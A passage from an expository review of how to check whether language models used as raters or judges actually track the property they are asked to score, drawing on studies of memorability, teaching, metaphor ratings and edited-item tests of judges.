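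The readout may also have caused some of the failures. The three readout rules agreed on the chosen description only about 60% of the time, and OLMo's score rose from 0.472 to about 0.60 under either of the other two rules. The models could not write out any reasoning before answering. With three other menus, such as one about whether the objects move, the models did not respond consistently to the items, so the whole result depends on the menu of sizes. Huynh has not yet collected human answers, and people might also find the game hard.

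Another part of the study shows how a constant rater can seem to give varied answers. Huynh labeled the descriptions with letters and asked the model to answer with a letter. In 11 of 32 tests, the model chose the same letter every time. Because the order of the descriptions changed from prompt to prompt, that letter matched each description almost equally often, and a researcher who recorded only the descriptions would have seen varied answers.

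### Ratings of memorability

The same gap appears in ordinary rating tasks. In *To Words and Beyond*, Clark, Arriaga and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how memorable words and sentences are, from 0 to 1. They compared the ratings with results from experiments in which people had to notice when a word or sentence was repeated. "Does olive oil work for tanning?" scored 0.98 in the experiment, and "We want to make it better" scored 0.56.

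GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B produced ratings that were essentially uncorrelated with these results, and adding three solved examples to the prompt didn't help. The ratings must have varied, because the correlation is undefined for a constant rater. Clark and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 527 words or 625 sentences and tested them on the rest. The fine-tuned models' ratings accounted for 53% to 59% of the variance in memorability for words and 45% to 49% for sentences. Predictions from simple features, such as a word's frequency and number of meanings, accounted for 28% for words and 32% for sentences.

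The original ratings do not show that the models misunderstood the question. People understand what "memorable" means, but their judgments of which sentences are memorable correlate at only 0.24 with the experimental results. For images, people's judgments correlate negatively with actual memorability. A model could likewise interpret the question correctly and still fail to predict which sentences people remember.

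Fine-tuning doesn't settle the question either. Clark and colleagues suggest that the models already contained most of the relevant information and that training made it available, but several hundred examples might also have taught the models which features to use. Either way, using the models' original ratings to select memorable sentences would have worked about as well as choosing sentences at random.

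The models did better on another property that people don't usually judge directly. Without training or examples, their estimates of how long readers look at each word accounted for about 27% of the variance in eye-tracking data. Reading times depend heavily on a word's length and frequency, which are much easier to infer from text than whether people will remember the word.

### Ratings of teaching

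A model can also produce consistent ratings that don't match the outcome people care about. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) gave 16 models transcripts of American fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons. The models rated aspects of the teaching, such as how well the teacher dealt with the causes of students' mistakes. Trained experts had rated the same lessons from video. Hardy and Kim also had estimates of how much more or less each teacher's students had learned over the year than their earlier results and circumstances would predict.

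The models' ratings agreed more with each other than with the experts' ratings. Their scores for different aspects of teaching were also more closely correlated than the experts' scores, as if each model had scored every aspect from one general impression of the lesson. Hardy and Kim report that they noticed the models' high consistency before discovering that the ratings did not match what they were supposed to predict.

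Kendall's tau measures how closely the ratings and the learning gains agree on the order of the lessons. It is 1 if the orders are the same, −1 if they are opposite and 0 if they are unrelated. For handling students' mistakes, the typical model's ratings had a tau of about −0.15 with the learning gains. Combining several models, with more weight on those that did well on a test of teaching knowledge, lowered tau to −0.28. Averaging removes only the errors that differ between models, so any error they share remains.

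These results are stronger evidence against using the ratings to predict learning than against the models' understanding of the instruction. The prompt asked how well the teacher dealt with mistakes, not how much the class would learn. Experts who understood that question did little better at predicting learning, as their ratings had a tau of 0.02 with the learning gains. The learning measure is also noisy and covers a whole year, while each transcript covers a short part of one lesson. Comparing the models' ratings with the experts' is a better test of whether the models applied the instruction, and the evidence from that comparison is that the models did not separate the aspects of teaching as the experts did.

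### Ratings of metaphors

In other cases, varied ratings match human judgments well. Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025), in *Can GPT replace human raters?*, had three OpenAI models rate 687 metaphors in English and Italian, such as "Sarcasm is a knife". The models received nearly the same instructions as the people in the original studies. They rated how familiar a metaphor is, how easily it brings an image to mind (imageability), and how natural or suitable it sounds (comprehensibility). The table shows the correlations with human ratings:

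| Rating | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility, English | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Familiarity, English | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Familiarity, Italian | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Imageability, English | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Imageability, Italian | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.65 |

When the researchers repeated the ratings, the two sets correlated at 0.97 or higher for every model and scale in the table. On the familiarity of Italian metaphors, both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98 between the two sets, but GPT-4o's ratings were far closer to the human ones, so repeating the ratings would not have shown which model to use.

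Mangiaterra and colleagues also compared the models' ratings with human response times. In an earlier experiment, people had decided as fast as they could whether each of 64 Italian metaphors made sense, and they were faster with familiar metaphors. GPT-4o's familiarity ratings predicted these response times almost as well as human ratings did. GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings were not significantly related to them.

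The agreement was weaker for some kinds of metaphor. GPT-4o's familiarity ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.77 for metaphors about mental qualities, such as "Parents are shields", but at 0.60 for metaphors about physical qualities, such as "Some singers are nightingales". The models also tended to rate well-known metaphors as less familiar than people did. Human imageability ratings predicted a pattern of brain activity in people reading the metaphors, but none of the models' imageability ratings did. Some of the human ratings may have been in the models' training data, although the ratings for 364 of the metaphors were not online before the models' knowledge cutoff. All three models are now old, so these exceptions may not apply to current models.

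### Why variation is necessary but not sufficient

Scores that measure a property must vary across items that differ in it, provided the scale is fine enough to show the difference. If the scores don't vary, they can't be used to distinguish those items. The model may still understand the task, because a strong label prior can hide that understanding, and a rater with very little information has good reason to give scores near the average.

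Variation across items is never enough to show understanding, because a rater's scores can always vary with some property other than the one it was asked to rate. In Kishore's simulated models, part of the variation came from length. A program that scored essays only by word count could use the whole scale and have an item variance share of 100% without access to the instruction.

More items or more repeat runs would not expose such a program, because its scores really do depend on the items. A researcher needs an outside reference, which is some information about the property that doesn't come from the model's own scores. There are several kinds:

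- **Human ratings** are the usual choice, and they work best when people are good judges of the property. They would be a poor guide to which sentences people remember.
- **A measured outcome**, such as response times or the results of a memory test, does not rely on anyone's opinion. But it may be noisy, or may measure something other than what the instruction asks about.
- **A calculated answer**, as in the signalling game, is exact. It is mostly available for artificial tasks, and doing well on those may not carry over to essays or news reports.
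- **Edited items** differ from the originals in one known respect, so the researcher knows which way the score should move without knowing what it should be.

A model can also agree with reference labels by relying on the wrong feature. Chen and colleagues trained simple programs to predict which of two chatbot responses people had preferred in MT-Bench, a widely used collection of comparisons. Using only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting, the programs matched 67.4% of the human votes, compared with 50% for guessing. RewardBench, another collection, tried to avoid rewarding a preference for long responses by making sure that the better response was no longer than the worse one, so always choosing the shorter response gives the right answer 59.7% of the time. A judge that agrees with 65% of such labels may therefore be relying only on surface features, not quality.

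### Testing a rater with edited items

Edited items make it possible to separate features that normally occur together. Take the made-up essay that argues for a later start to the school day, which a model has to rate for how well it supports its claim. Its evidence is sleepy students and the opinion of doctors. The table shows how three simple raters would react to four edits:

| Edit | Correct reaction | Always gives 4 | Scores by length | Scores by support |
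|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put each sentence on a new line | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Delete the evidence | Lower | No change | Lower | Lower |
| Replace the evidence with equally long remarks about lunch | Lower | No change | No change | Lower |
| Keep the evidence and add remarks about lunch | No change | No change | Higher | No change |

Deleting the evidence from an essay exposes a model that gives every essay the same score, but not one that scores by length, because the deletion also shortens the essay. Replacing the evidence with equally long remarks about lunch rules out length as the cause of a lower score. The remarks themselves might still lower the score, so the test also needs a copy that contains both the remarks and the evidence.

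Testing one essay is not enough, because a small change in quality may not change a whole-number score, and a score may also change at random. A researcher should make the same edits to many essays and compare how often each edit changes the score. If a rater's scores change at random, they will change about as often when line breaks are added as when the evidence is removed.

Chen and colleagues did this with scientific claims. The judges had to decide whether a claim went beyond its evidence. One example was that a method "may improve performance in this basin". Changing "this basin" to "all basins" broadens the claim, and changing "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves" makes it more certain. Neutral edits changed only the formatting, style or clause order.

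Three annotators checked the edits. In one early batch, a language model had added phrases such as "as is well known", which were meant to be neutral, but the annotators found that most of these edits changed what the sentence claimed. The final test used only the edits that a majority of the annotators judged to have the intended effect, 246 meaningful and 96 neutral.

The seven judges were small or inexpensive models. Each gave graded scores, which Chen and colleagues converted into verdicts with a cut-off that left at least 90% of verdicts unchanged after neutral edits. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 138 of the 246 meaningful edits (56%) and 8 of the 96 neutral ones (8%). Llama 4 Scout changed its verdict after only 23 of the meaningful edits (9%) and 2 of the neutral ones (2%). Averages for all seven judges show which changes they tended to miss:

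| Edit | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Extends the claim to another area | 44.5% |
| Removes the conditions under which the result held | 37.9% |
| Adds a word that makes the claim more emphatic | 23.5% |
| Removes a hedge such as "may" | 21.0% |
| Changes the order of the clauses | 8.4% |
| Changes the formatting | 2.9% |

The judges did respond to meaning, since even removing a hedge changed their verdicts far more often than changing the formatting did, though it usually left them unchanged. All seven judges caught overly broad claims more often than overly certain ones. The size of the edits doesn't explain this difference, because both kinds changed the length of the text by about 5%. Some judges may have detected changes that were too small to alter their verdicts, so these figures are a lower limit on what they could detect.

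*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) also generates edits that should reverse a judge's decision, along with paraphrases and layout changes that should not. In *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), spelling errors had no noticeable effect on an automated scoring system until more than 30% of the characters were wrong. Older scoring systems had rewarded duplicated text, but duplication generally lowered this system's scores, so it was not simply giving higher marks to longer answers.
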